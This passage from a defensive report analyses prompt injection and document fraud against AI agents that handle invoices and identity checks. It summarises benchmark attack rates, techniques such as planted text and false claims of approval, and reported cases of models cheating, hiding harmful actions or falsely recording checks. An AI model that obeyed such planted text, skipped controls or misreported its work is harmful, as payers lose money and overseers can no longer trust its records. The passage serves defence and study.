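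In another of AFP's cases, a phone call seemed to confirm the altered details, and the organisation found the fraud only after contacting the real client. AFP doesn't report which number staff called, but a number printed on the fraudster's invoice would reach the fraudster. Staff should call the number that was in the supplier's record before the request arrived. An agent that can edit phone numbers is nearly as dangerous as one that can edit account numbers.

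A company has no known phone number to call for a new supplier. Sumit Advani, a former treasurer quoted by AFP, had new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call, a rule his company introduced after someone used a deepfake to request a wire payment. A video call alone is weaker evidence than it used to be. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* recounts the 2024 fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee approved 15 transfers worth about 25 million dollars after a call on which AI had generated every other participant. Calling a number from a public company register or a signed contract is safer, because the paying company chooses whom it contacts.

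### Matching the payee's name to the account

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a customer authorises a transfer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets this duty and gives banks in the other member states until 9 July 2027. Kirchmann, in *Verification of Payee*, describes the steps for the Euro Banking Association, an industry body:

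1. The payer gives its bank the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares them with its own customer records.
4. The answer goes back to the payer, who authorises or cancels the payment.

The European Payments Council, which runs the Verification of Payee scheme, defines four answers: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. By October 2026, 2,724 of the 2,806 providers in its register were answering verification requests, according to The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026). PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve introduced a similar tool for banks in January 2026.

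The check works against the fraud in the manufacturer's example, where a known supplier's name appears beside someone else's account number. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, singles out this kind of swap as what the check can stop. The bank's checking service handled 57.4 million requests in its first five months. In a February 2026 survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check when making a transfer, and half of those said that it or an equivalent service had helped them avoid a wrong payment.

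When a bank checks whether a payee's name matches the account, the payment system should send the name on the existing supplier record, not the one on the invoice. A fraudster can invoice under the name of a company that really owns the account, and if the agent copies both the name and the account number from that invoice, the bank will report a match.

The regulation also limits what the check can do for companies. A bank may not stop a customer from authorising a payment because of the result. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments as one file, which is how large companies usually pay their suppliers. The Euro Banking Association's *Implementing VOP for bulks* explains that lawmakers designed the requirements mainly for consumers and warns of problems for corporate payment runs.

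Early figures from Luxembourg show why a finance department might want to switch the check off. According to ABBL, the country's bankers' association, 60% of checks produced a match, 19% a close match, 14% no match and 7% no verification. At those rates, a manufacturer that held every payment without a full match would hold 40% of them. Kirchmann attributes many mismatches to trade names, shortened names and accounts that collect money for several parties, and says customers who see too many warnings may start to ignore them. A company can reduce mismatches by storing each supplier's registered name once someone has cleared a mismatch. If both banks support it, the regulation also lets them compare a tax number or company identifier instead of a name, which avoids most disputes over spelling.

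A match doesn't prove the payment is safe. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud* explains that the check is very good at preventing mistakes but less effective against organised fraud, because criminals use accounts whose names look right or borrow real customers' accounts. When a supplier's account changes, a company still needs to confirm the change by phone.

### Limits, delays and structured invoices

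Under the same regulation, customers can set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per transaction, and the bank must refuse any order that exceeds it. Planted text can't override this limit because the bank applies it outside the company's software. But customers can change the limit at any time before placing an order, so the company should not give the agent permission to change it. A limit caps the loss from any of the three effects but doesn't prevent it, and it misses small thefts such as the three-dollar licence fee that Zscaler studied.

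Delaying a payment gives people time to notice fraud. Instant transfers in euros reach the payee within ten seconds, and The Paypers reports that banks try to recall them for fraud at ten times the rate of ordinary transfers. A company can hold the first payment to a new account for a few days and notify the supplier through the contact details it already had. This helps against false account numbers and misused rights, although urgent payments to new suppliers will also have to wait.

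Structured electronic invoices remove one source of false values. The supplier sends a data file with a separate field for each item, and ordinary software reads the fields. No language model has to extract the amount, so planted text can't change it before it reaches the rule engine. In Europe, these files usually follow the EN 16931 standard. Italy has required most domestic businesses to exchange such invoices through its tax authority's platform since 2019, Belgium has required them between domestic companies since January 2026, and the EU will require them for cross-border trade between companies from July 2030.

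Fraudsters can still put their own account number in the correct field, so it is still necessary to compare it with the supplier record. These invoices can also contain free-text notes and attachments, which expose any agent that reads them to hidden instructions. Some formats combine a PDF for people with a data file for software, and the two may differ. A manager could then approve one amount while the system pays another, so the approval screen should show the figures from the data file that the payment system will use.

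### Checks on an identity upload

Most passports now contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, which the issuing state has digitally signed. An applicant holds the passport against a phone, and the bank's software reads the chip by radio. It then verifies the data in three steps:

1. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each group of data on the chip.
2. It compares those fingerprints with a list stored on the chip.
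3. It checks the state's signature on that list, using a certificate that the state has published.

If a forger changes one letter of the name on the chip, the data's fingerprint no longer matches the signed list, and the forger can't sign a new list without the state's secret key. The bank gets the name and date of birth from the chip, so no language model has to read the page. In TrendAI's passport test, the pipeline would have had no reason to read the planted text if it had taken its data from a chip. A complete copy of a genuine chip would still have a valid signature, so many chips also hold a key that nobody can read out, and the software tests whether the chip has it. The bank must still compare the photograph with the applicant's face.

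Some applicants have no suitable phone or document to read a chip from, so banks usually keep photo upload as a fallback. A photograph or scan of a passport contains no chip data, and an attacker would choose this route, so a bank should send those files to a person or ask for further evidence.

Digital identity wallets extend the same idea. These phone apps store credentials signed by a government or another issuer and pass on only the details a bank requests, along with the issuer's signature. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer one by about the end of 2026. Like the chip, a wallet protects against false values about a person's identity. It could establish who the property company's director is, but the bank would still have to find out who is behind the trust.

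For companies, the bank can look up the applicant in the official company register. It should query the register directly, because an uploaded extract still comes from the applicant, and a link in the papers could lead to a fake register. The bank would use the property company's registration number to find the holding company, then look up that company's shareholders. A rule engine can also require every chain of ownership to end in a named person. The shortened record in the earlier example stopped at the holding company, so it would fail this test and the file would stay open.

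Planted text could also put a false owner in the extracted data, which would satisfy the rule. A check against the register would reveal this if the register listed the trustee as a shareholder of the holding company. But many registers record what companies file, often without much verification. Where the register doesn't show the trust, the bank would need the trust deed and someone to read it.

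Searches for sanctions and political exposure already use outside lists, but they work only if the bank enters the right names. Whenever possible, those names should come from the chip, the wallet or the register, not from what the agent extracts. A list that links the former minister to a spouse also gives the bank a name that the applicant's papers may have left out.

Banks that offer instant transfers in euros must also compare all their customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to those lists. Software can run this check from the customer database, so the check would catch a sanctioned customer even if an agent had skipped the search when the account was opened. It wouldn't find the minister, because politically exposed persons aren't on those lists, or hidden owners whose names never reached the database.

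### Reviewing closed cases

COSO recommends that companies periodically compare extracted data with the source material and have people review a sample of transactions. In KYC, an analyst would read the original documents in a closed file without looking at the agent's conclusion, then rate the customer's risk again. This can reveal a skipped step or a false value long after the event, but the customer will have had an account in the meantime.

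Random sampling finds common errors much more easily than rare attacks. If a share *p* of the closed files contains a waived check and analysts redo *n* files perfectly, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one file in 1,000 is affected, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one affected file. The bank would have to redo about 3,000 files to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling works better if analysts choose files where a waived check would matter most, such as those for companies that received a standard rating despite being owned by other companies. Once analysts find one case, they can search all stored documents for similar text.

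### Where a person signs off

Human approval is most useful just before an action that the company can't undo. For invoices, this means before a payment leaves and before a new bank account takes effect on a supplier's record. For identity documents, it means before an account opens, because a bank can close an account it shouldn't have opened, but money may already have passed through it. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises the general principle that the amount of human review should depend on the risk of each use and how much the AI's output drives the decision.

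Approval thresholds, such as the manufacturer's 10,000 euros, keep the number of approvals manageable. The system must check both the amount it will actually pay and the total of recent invoices from the same supplier against the threshold. Without the second check, a fraudster could avoid approval by splitting 48,000 euros into five invoices of 9,600.

A company can also require a person's approval whenever a check would be reduced, regardless of the amount. This covers paying an invoice that has no delivery record, skipping the call about a new account, lowering a customer's risk rating, and closing a file that lacks a required document. It is the most direct safeguard against waived checks, but it works only if the system notices that a check is being reduced. The system may not notice if a false record makes the property company look simple from the beginning. A bank could address this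 by using the register to set the starting level of checks. If the register shows that another company owns the applicant, the file starts at enhanced due diligence and only a person can lower it. That costs far less than starting every applicant there.

The approver should see the original document, the extracted fields and the rule that sent the case to a person. Comparing the first two, the approver can notice, for example, that the page shows 48,000 euros but the record shows 4,800. The approver can use the rule to see where to look, such as at an account number that differs from the supplier's record. The screen should also show the value from the independent source, since the document itself may be forged, like the board minutes in the newsroom shop.

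The agent's summary is a poor substitute for these materials. If planted text shaped the summary, the approver will probably repeat the agent's mistake, as the simulated users did when GPT-5 gave them a slanted recommendation. The case system should assemble the approver's screen so that the agent can't leave out an important page.

People also approve carelessly when they see too many cases, so a company has to decide which cases need human review. In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts a bookkeeping entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to judge it. The confidence threshold is useful for blurred scans but offers less protection against planted text, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may be highly confident in the false value.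 The policy exceptions should therefore come from the independent checks.

### When the agent runs the checks itself

All these checks can fail if the company leaves them to the agent. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to arrange the call to the supplier and record the result. If planted text made the agent treat the account as already confirmed, the agent would skip the call but record that it took place. An auditor who read the record would find nothing wrong.

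Eftsure cites a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five leading models broke rules or cheated to complete cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when questioned. Eftsure also describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, that let text hidden on a web page rewrite the agent's settings. Kiro's approval prompt was meant to prevent this but didn't stop the attack. Neither example involved payments, and Eftsure sells payment verification, but both are evidence against relying on any control that depends on the agent's cooperation.

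Supporters of the third view reply that the payment system or the case system must enforce each check and block the next step without evidence the agent can't produce. The agent may still prepare the work.

| Check | What an agent could do if it ran the check | What should enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and delivery matching | Report a match that doesn't exist | Payment system compares the records itself |
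| Separate duties | Use both permissions | Access system never gives both to one identity |
| Call about new bank details | Record a call that nobody made | New account stays on hold until an employee releases it from their own login |
| Payee name check | Authorise the payment despite a mismatch | Payment system receives the bank's answer directly and holds the payment |
| Payment limit | Raise the limit | Bank refuses the order, and only a person can change the limit |
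| Passport chip | Enter a name from the printed page instead | KYC system accepts the name only with a valid signature |
| Register and sanctions searches | Search for the wrong name | Case system runs the searches with names from the chip or register |
| Human sign-off | Mark the case as approved | System accepts approval only from an authorised person's login |

US companies have long used a similar arrangement for cheques, called Positive Pay. A company gives its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank flags or refuses any that differ, so it doesn't have to judge whether a cheque looks genuine. Several organisations in the AFP survey reported that Positive Pay had blocked fraudulent cheques, some for more than 100,000 dollars.

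Enforcement also depends on who can change the rules, as Bankr learned after its developers removed the block on Grok's replies. COSO recommends locking the settings of automated posting systems, requiring several people to approve any change, and testing a sample of transactions afterwards. An agent shouldn't be able to edit those settings. As Eftsure advises, the log should come from the payment system or database the agent calls, so that an investigator doesn't have to trust the agent's account of its own actions.

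Such holds apply to staff as well. Some of the losses AFP describes happened because employees skipped the call, and locking each new account until a second person released it would have stopped those payments too. Small companies will find this hardest, because the same person may handle both supplier records and payments. They could ask the owner or an outside accountant to release new accounts, though an honest supplier that has changed banks would then have to wait a few days.

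## How often current models give way in financial tasks

If an agent almost never followed planted text, a company could rely more on the model and its filters and need fewer callbacks, holds and second approvers, which take time. A company might manage one successful attack in ten thousand attempts the way it manages phishing, but not one in ten. In published tests, attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Differences in how testers attacked and what they counted explain as much of that range as differences between the models do.

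### FinVault: 856 attacks on simulated finance agents

The fullest test in finance is *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026), a collection of simulated cases that Jia and colleagues later used for FinHarness. It has 31 scenarios, each with a working database that the agent can change through its tools. Each scenario contains three to five weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, such as approving a loan above the limit or sending money despite a sanctions match, for a total of 107. Specialists drafted attacks on each weakness using eight techniques, a language model produced variants, and security experts checked them. The final set has 856 attacks and 107 honest requests. The researchers judged whether an attack succeeded mainly by what the agent did with its tools and records, since an agent can write a reassuring answer and still approve a loan above the limit.

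In one case, an attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to approve a loan of 1.5 million yuan for an applicant who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent applied the lender's cap of 15 times monthly income and refused. In another, a false claim that a transfer was only a test led the agent to split it into ten parts, which avoided the reporting of large transactions. This control failed because it relied on the agent to judge whether the reporting rule applied. Software that adds up a customer's transfers and reports the total would still have worked.

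The researchers tested ten models without any added defence. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column gives the share of the 107 weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques exploited.

| Model | All attacks | Compliance and anti-money-laundering scenarios | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 52.1% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 44.3% | 81.3% |
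| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 36.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 34.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 32.8% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 14.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.2% |

Nine of the ten models did worse in the compliance group than their own average. The group's failure rates, from 11.5% to 52.1%, can't serve as failure rates for KYC agents unless the paper's list of scenarios is wrong. In that list, the group has only one KYC scenario, at a cryptocurrency exchange, alongside trading strategies, tax planning and the management of insurance agents. Due diligence on corporate accounts appears under payments.

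Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that persuasion works better than technical tricks. This holds for the weaker models. Against Qwen3-Max, role play succeeded 64.5% of the time and attacks that imitate a tool's data format 38.3%. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 don't show this pattern, because each technique succeeded between 4 and 10 times out of 107, too few to rank them. The researchers attribute the Claude models' low rates to a stricter separation of the operator's instructions from the user's text and a tendency to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

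The researchers also tested three guard models, which read a conversation and flag attacks. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61.1% of the attacks but also flagged 29.9% of the honest requests. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, it would raise about 299 false alarms per 1,000 requests and have a 61% chance of catching the attack. Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of honest requests (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%). Meta built both models to recognise broad categories of harmful content, so this test was outside their intended use. Even with a policy written for financial risks, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 22.1% of the attacks and flagged 12.2% of the honest requests.

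FinVault mainly tests attacks made through the user's request, as if a dishonest customer were typing to a bank's assistant. With a hostile invoice, the request comes from the company's own staff and the attack is in the document. Models can respond very differently to these two kinds of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts, where the user tries to override the rules. It succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often, when the text was in material that the agent read through a tool.

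FinVault's agents also have more authority than a careful company would give them. In the scenario on cross-border transfers, the tool that sends the money has a setting that overrides a sanctions match. If only a compliance officer could change that setting, no wording could make any model override a match. The rates therefore apply to agents that decide and act alone. Developers have also replaced most of the ten models since January.

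### AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) comes closer to the invoice problem because the planted text is in something the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. In its banking part, an agent handles a user's everyday payments. A typical task is to pay a bill stored in a file, which the agent must open to learn whom to pay and how much. The 144 cases pair 16 such tasks with nine attacker goals, such as a payment to the attacker's account. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that generates fresh attacks, sorts the 16 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Four are fully specified, eleven leave some detail for the agent to fill in, and one leaves open what the agent should do.

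Plain injected commands rarely work on these tasks any more. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September 2026) reported 896 trials per model with AgentDojo's tools, some with text planted in bank transactions. Plain commands succeeded in at most 0.1% of trials in every category of harm for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old open model, where they succeeded in 13.4%.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) found no successful attacks on two current models without any defence, but it tested only 20 banking cases and one fixed attack. Zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In the same experiment, a gateway outside the agent that allowed only listed payees blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, which hints that the models' resistance was incomplete. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment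 to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A common defence that marks outside text as data didn't help, and two of the 20 attacks on one of the models succeeded with it in place.

In August 2026, a newly designed attack succeeded far more often on the same 144 cases. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports success rates of 57.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 65.3% against both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and 88.9% against Qwen3-235B. All four are older models, and none had a defence. The agent often mentioned the unwanted payment in its closing message, and the attack succeeded without such a mention in only 17% to 44% of cases. A list of approved payees, enforced by the payment system, would have blocked the payments that went to strangers.

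The attacks that Zhang and colleagues pooled succeeded on some banking tasks even against the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. According to their appendix, Haiku 4.5 resisted every fixed attack under its default instructions, partly because it kept postponing payments whose details were incomplete. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask questions. Yang, Li and colleagues had noticed the same habit of asking questions in FinVault. A finance department that tells its agent not to bother staff with queries probably gives up some of the resistance reported in the developer's tests.

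Defences tested only against fixed attacks have in general done much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### What the developers publish

Each developer decides which tests to publish, how many attempts to allow and whether to leave its extra safeguards on. VentureBeat compared the developers' documents available in mid-2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic covered four settings (tools, coding, computer use and browsing), with up to 100 attempts in one test and up to 200 in others. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score, from a test that used known attacks against connections to outside services. Google published no prompt injection results for the Gemini 3 series.

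OpenAI's later *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models scored too well on the common tests for the results to tell them apart, and that it trained a model to attack them. In August, the success rates for attacks through tools, averaged over OpenAI's own test environments, were 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order is reversed on the benchmark of the security firm Gray Swan, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, so the model that did best in OpenAI's tests did worst in Gray Swan's.

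Claude Opus 5 did far better on that benchmark. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions.

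Companies that process thousands of invoices may prefer a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to the model with FinVault's lowest rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests with attackers who adapt. It was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly where the agent operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic ran most of these tests without its additional production safeguards, so customers who have them may see fewer successful attacks.

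The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, even with no safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. An invoice agent that clicks through accounting software probably resembles the graphical case more than the coding one.

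The figures for Google's models come from outside researchers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, ran a public competition. Gray Swan, which organised it, says that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

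Yet Opus 4.5 gave way to 4.7% of single attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, nine times its rate in the competition. The benchmark uses attacks that Gray Swan rates as very strong, while the competition counted every attempt, however clumsy, and required concealment. The benchmark better represents a fraudster who copies a proven text, while the competition better represents a beginner.

### What repetition does to a low rate

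A fraudster can send more than one document. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts follows the same formula as the sampling of closed files:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds 6.7% of the time, Haiku 4.5's average in FinVault, would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. At 0.5%, the best model's rate in the competition, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but several tests measured both single attempts and series, so the formula behind these estimates can be checked.

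| Model and test | One attempt | Series, as measured | Series, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, FinVault, eight techniques | 6.7% | 26.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
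| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula overstates the danger in every row, and by a lot for long series of attempts. The main reason is that an average mixes situations in which the model is easy to fool with others in which it is nearly immune. If the model always gives way in half of a test's scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after ten. Sending the same file again also gains little if the agent gives the same answer each time. Yang, Li and colleagues tried to ensure this in FinVault by removing the randomness from the models' output, but commercial agents usually keep some of it, so a second upload can get a different answer.

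The same unevenness can make the average understate the risk, as in Anthropic's computer-use test, where Opus 5 had a single weak scenario. At the average success rate of 0.54%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 5%, but at the weak scenario's 7.5% it is about 54%. A company doesn't know in advance whether its invoice process is as vulnerable as the weak scenario.

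Attackers also learn from the answers they get. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, using four-round financial conversations in which an attacking model read each reply before choosing its next approach. Violations rose by 159% on average in the second round, and by 280% for attacks that abused privileges or business processes. The sender of an invoice sees almost nothing by comparison, perhaps only whether the money arrives. A KYC applicant sees more, because a request for another document reveals that the file did not pass. A bank can reveal less by asking for the missing item without explaining which rule led to the request.

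### What a limit on uploads changes

A firm can limit the number of attempts, though it can't set how often each one succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, allowing three uploads instead of 200 cuts the attacker's overall chance from 63% to 1.5%. At 6.7% per attempt, three uploads still give a 19% chance, so a limit helps far more when the model is resistant. After the third upload, a person should take over the file, since honest applicants also send blurred photographs and need another way to complete their application. The limit has to apply to the passport number or company registration, because an attacker can open a new account with a new email address in minutes.

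A simple count doesn't work for invoices, because an honest supplier may send 200 a year. The company could instead count rejected invoices and have a clerk handle everything from a supplier after its second or third rejection. It could also accept only one invoice from a new supplier until that one has been matched to an order and paid.

Detection can cut a series short even without a fixed limit. Suppose each attempt either succeeds with probability *p*, or triggers an alarm with probability *d* that makes the firm stop dealing with the sender, or has no effect. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of ever succeeding is

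*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* at 0.5% and an alarm on one attempt in five, the attacker's overall chance of success is 2.4%, however many documents they are willing to send. With *p* at 6.7%, it is 25%. The alarm must be reliable enough to act on. A firm that dropped every sender flagged by Llama Guard 4 would lose almost a third of its honest customers on their first request. A scan for concealed text, such as Murray's, raises far fewer false alarms and is a much better trigger for the attacks it can detect.

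None of this stops a fraudster who spreads the attempts out. Sending one invoice to each of 200 companies also gives a 63% chance of at least one success, if each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the companies' agents fail independently, and no company sees more than one attempt. If all 200 use the same product, the likely outcome is closer to every attempt succeeding or every attempt failing. A victim's limit on attempts also doesn't apply when the fraudster buys a copy of the product and practises on it.

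How much risk a company can accept depends on how much one successful attack would cost it. If nothing but the model protected a 48,000 euro payment, a hostile invoice would cost the company 96 euros on average at Opus 5's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2%, and about 1,490 euros at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%. A large company that receives a few dozen such invoices a year could absorb the smaller loss and might reasonably decide not to phone about every change. A bank can't make the same calculation for a skipped due diligence check, because the cost of one wrongly opened account depends on what the customer later moves through it.

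## What still gets through: false data and inattentive reviewers

Suppose a company combines the second and third views. The model that reads an invoice has no tools, a rule engine decides which checks apply, and a manager approves the payment. Instructions in the invoice can no longer directly make the system skip checks, but the invoice can still contain false data, and the manager may not notice it.

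### A false statement needs no hidden instruction

An invoice can list a fraudster's bank account as the supplier's. An applicant's papers can describe stolen money as the proceeds of a business sale. Either document can also falsely state that a check has already taken place, such as a phone call in which the supplier confirmed the new account. An agent that copies such a statement into a field has read the page correctly, so a model that resisted every injection attack would be just as exposed to false data.

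This is ordinary document fraud, and the known losses from it are far larger than any so far linked to AI agents. In business email compromise, criminals pose by email as a supplier, colleague or lawyer and have a payment sent to their own account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion, about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, so the problem was already this big before companies began giving invoices to agents. Most of the money left by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The total covers more than invoices, and it omits victims who never complained.

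Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, with losses of 30.3 million dollars, or 1% of the total. PPC Land notes that the FBI applies its AI label only when the victim mentions AI, so the true share is probably higher. The FBI's examples are criminals who use AI to write emails or clone voices. A company whose own agent copied a false account number would probably file a complaint that didn't mention AI.

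The receiving bank can still stop such a payment, as one of the FBI's cases shows. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than 6 million dollars to a fraudster. The receiving bank had frozen the account a month earlier, after a fraud against a home buyer in Missouri, so it asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the money. Whatever check the city made on the payment details had failed, but the freeze worked because it relied on the account's history and not on anything the fraudster had written.

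Agents don't necessarily make this kind of fraud easier. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared AI models with human financial advisers. The advisers endorsed fraudulent investments 13 to 14% of the time, while the models almost never did. Under pressure from a motivated investor, 16 to 26% of the advisers held back warnings, compared with 0 to 8% of the models. However, those models had to judge whether an offer was sound, whereas an agent that only extracts fields from an invoice makes no such judgement. A well-forged invoice may also contain nothing suspicious, so the company still needs the comparisons with its own records and outside sources that the third view relies on.

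### PolicyGuard: a second model checks the claims

A claim that someone has already carried out a check is a special case. It looks like a fact, but an agent that accepts it will skip the check. A strict form can leave out any field for such claims, but many agents work through open-ended conversations where a form doesn't fit. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, tested a separate checker for these agents. It is a second language model that sits between the agent and the database:

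1. The agent can look up records freely, but any action that changes a record goes to the checker first.
2. The checker receives the proposed action, the company's written policy, a checklist for that action and the whole conversation, including what the agent's tools returned.
3. It marks each requirement as met or not met. It should count only what a tool result confirms and ignore what the customer merely says.
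4. It either lets the action through or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

Kang and colleagues tested the checker on a benchmark of simulated customer service, mainly for an airline. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent must refuse a request that breaks the policy. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four trials. Without the checker, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each refused correctly in 18 of the 24 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23. With the checker, all three refused correctly in all 24, and they completed at least as many legitimate tasks as before. The checker barely helped in the two other domains, where GPT-5.4 solved one more task out of 114 in retail and one more in telecoms.

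The researchers then attacked GPT-5.4, which served as both agent and checker. In two tests the simulated customer lied, claiming either that a supervisor had given approval or that the required steps had already been done. In a third, text planted in two tool results presented the request as already approved. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 24, in which the agent refused correctly in all four trials.

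| Test | Agent alone | With a checker that sees the policy | With a checker that sees the policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| False claim of a supervisor's approval | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| False claim that the steps were already done | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| False approval planted in tool results | 16 | 23 | 22 |

In the planted-text test, a forbidden action reached the database in 11 of 96 runs without the checker and in 2 of 96 with it. Kang and colleagues examined those two runs and found that the planted text had caused neither failure. The false supervisor's approval was the most effective lie against the checker, although it caused only three tasks to fail.

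The planted-text result is the most relevant to invoices, but also the least certain. The rule to trust only tool results protects against a lying customer, but an agent usually opens an invoice with a tool, so the supplier's claims arrive as a tool result. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't distinguish a proper data field from a remark in the same result, and that the resistance they measured applies only to the text they tried. They recommend sending typed data separately from free text and blocking the action whenever it's unclear who has authority over a field.

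The checker also made mistakes without any attack. In one case it accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, and in another its false claim that a certain flight existed. The airline's database rejected both bookings. A payment system could similarly reject an unknown account, but a bank has no database that would reject a false explanation of where an applicant's money came from. The checker was sometimes too strict as well. With Gemini, it rejected a customer's clear confirmation because the customer hadn't used the exact word the checklist led it to expect.

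A separate checker did better than the same agent reviewing its own work. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed actions with the same policy and checklist, it refused correctly in 20 of the 24 tasks, compared with all 24 for the separate checker. The checker cost about one cent and took about 13 seconds per task. But it is still a language model reading the same text as the agent, and the tasks were airline bookings, so the results are weak evidence about payments. A company could use a checker in addition to a payment system's fixed rules, but not in place of them.

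### How well people check an AI's recommendations

Most designs send the difficult cases to a person, who may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An approver faces a similar choice, because accepting an agent's file takes one click, while disputing it means opening the documents.

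Over-reliance isn't universal, though. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. The 705 from banking chose between pairs of loan applicants, and the others chose between job applicants. Some decided alone, some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some got advice from one that used both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

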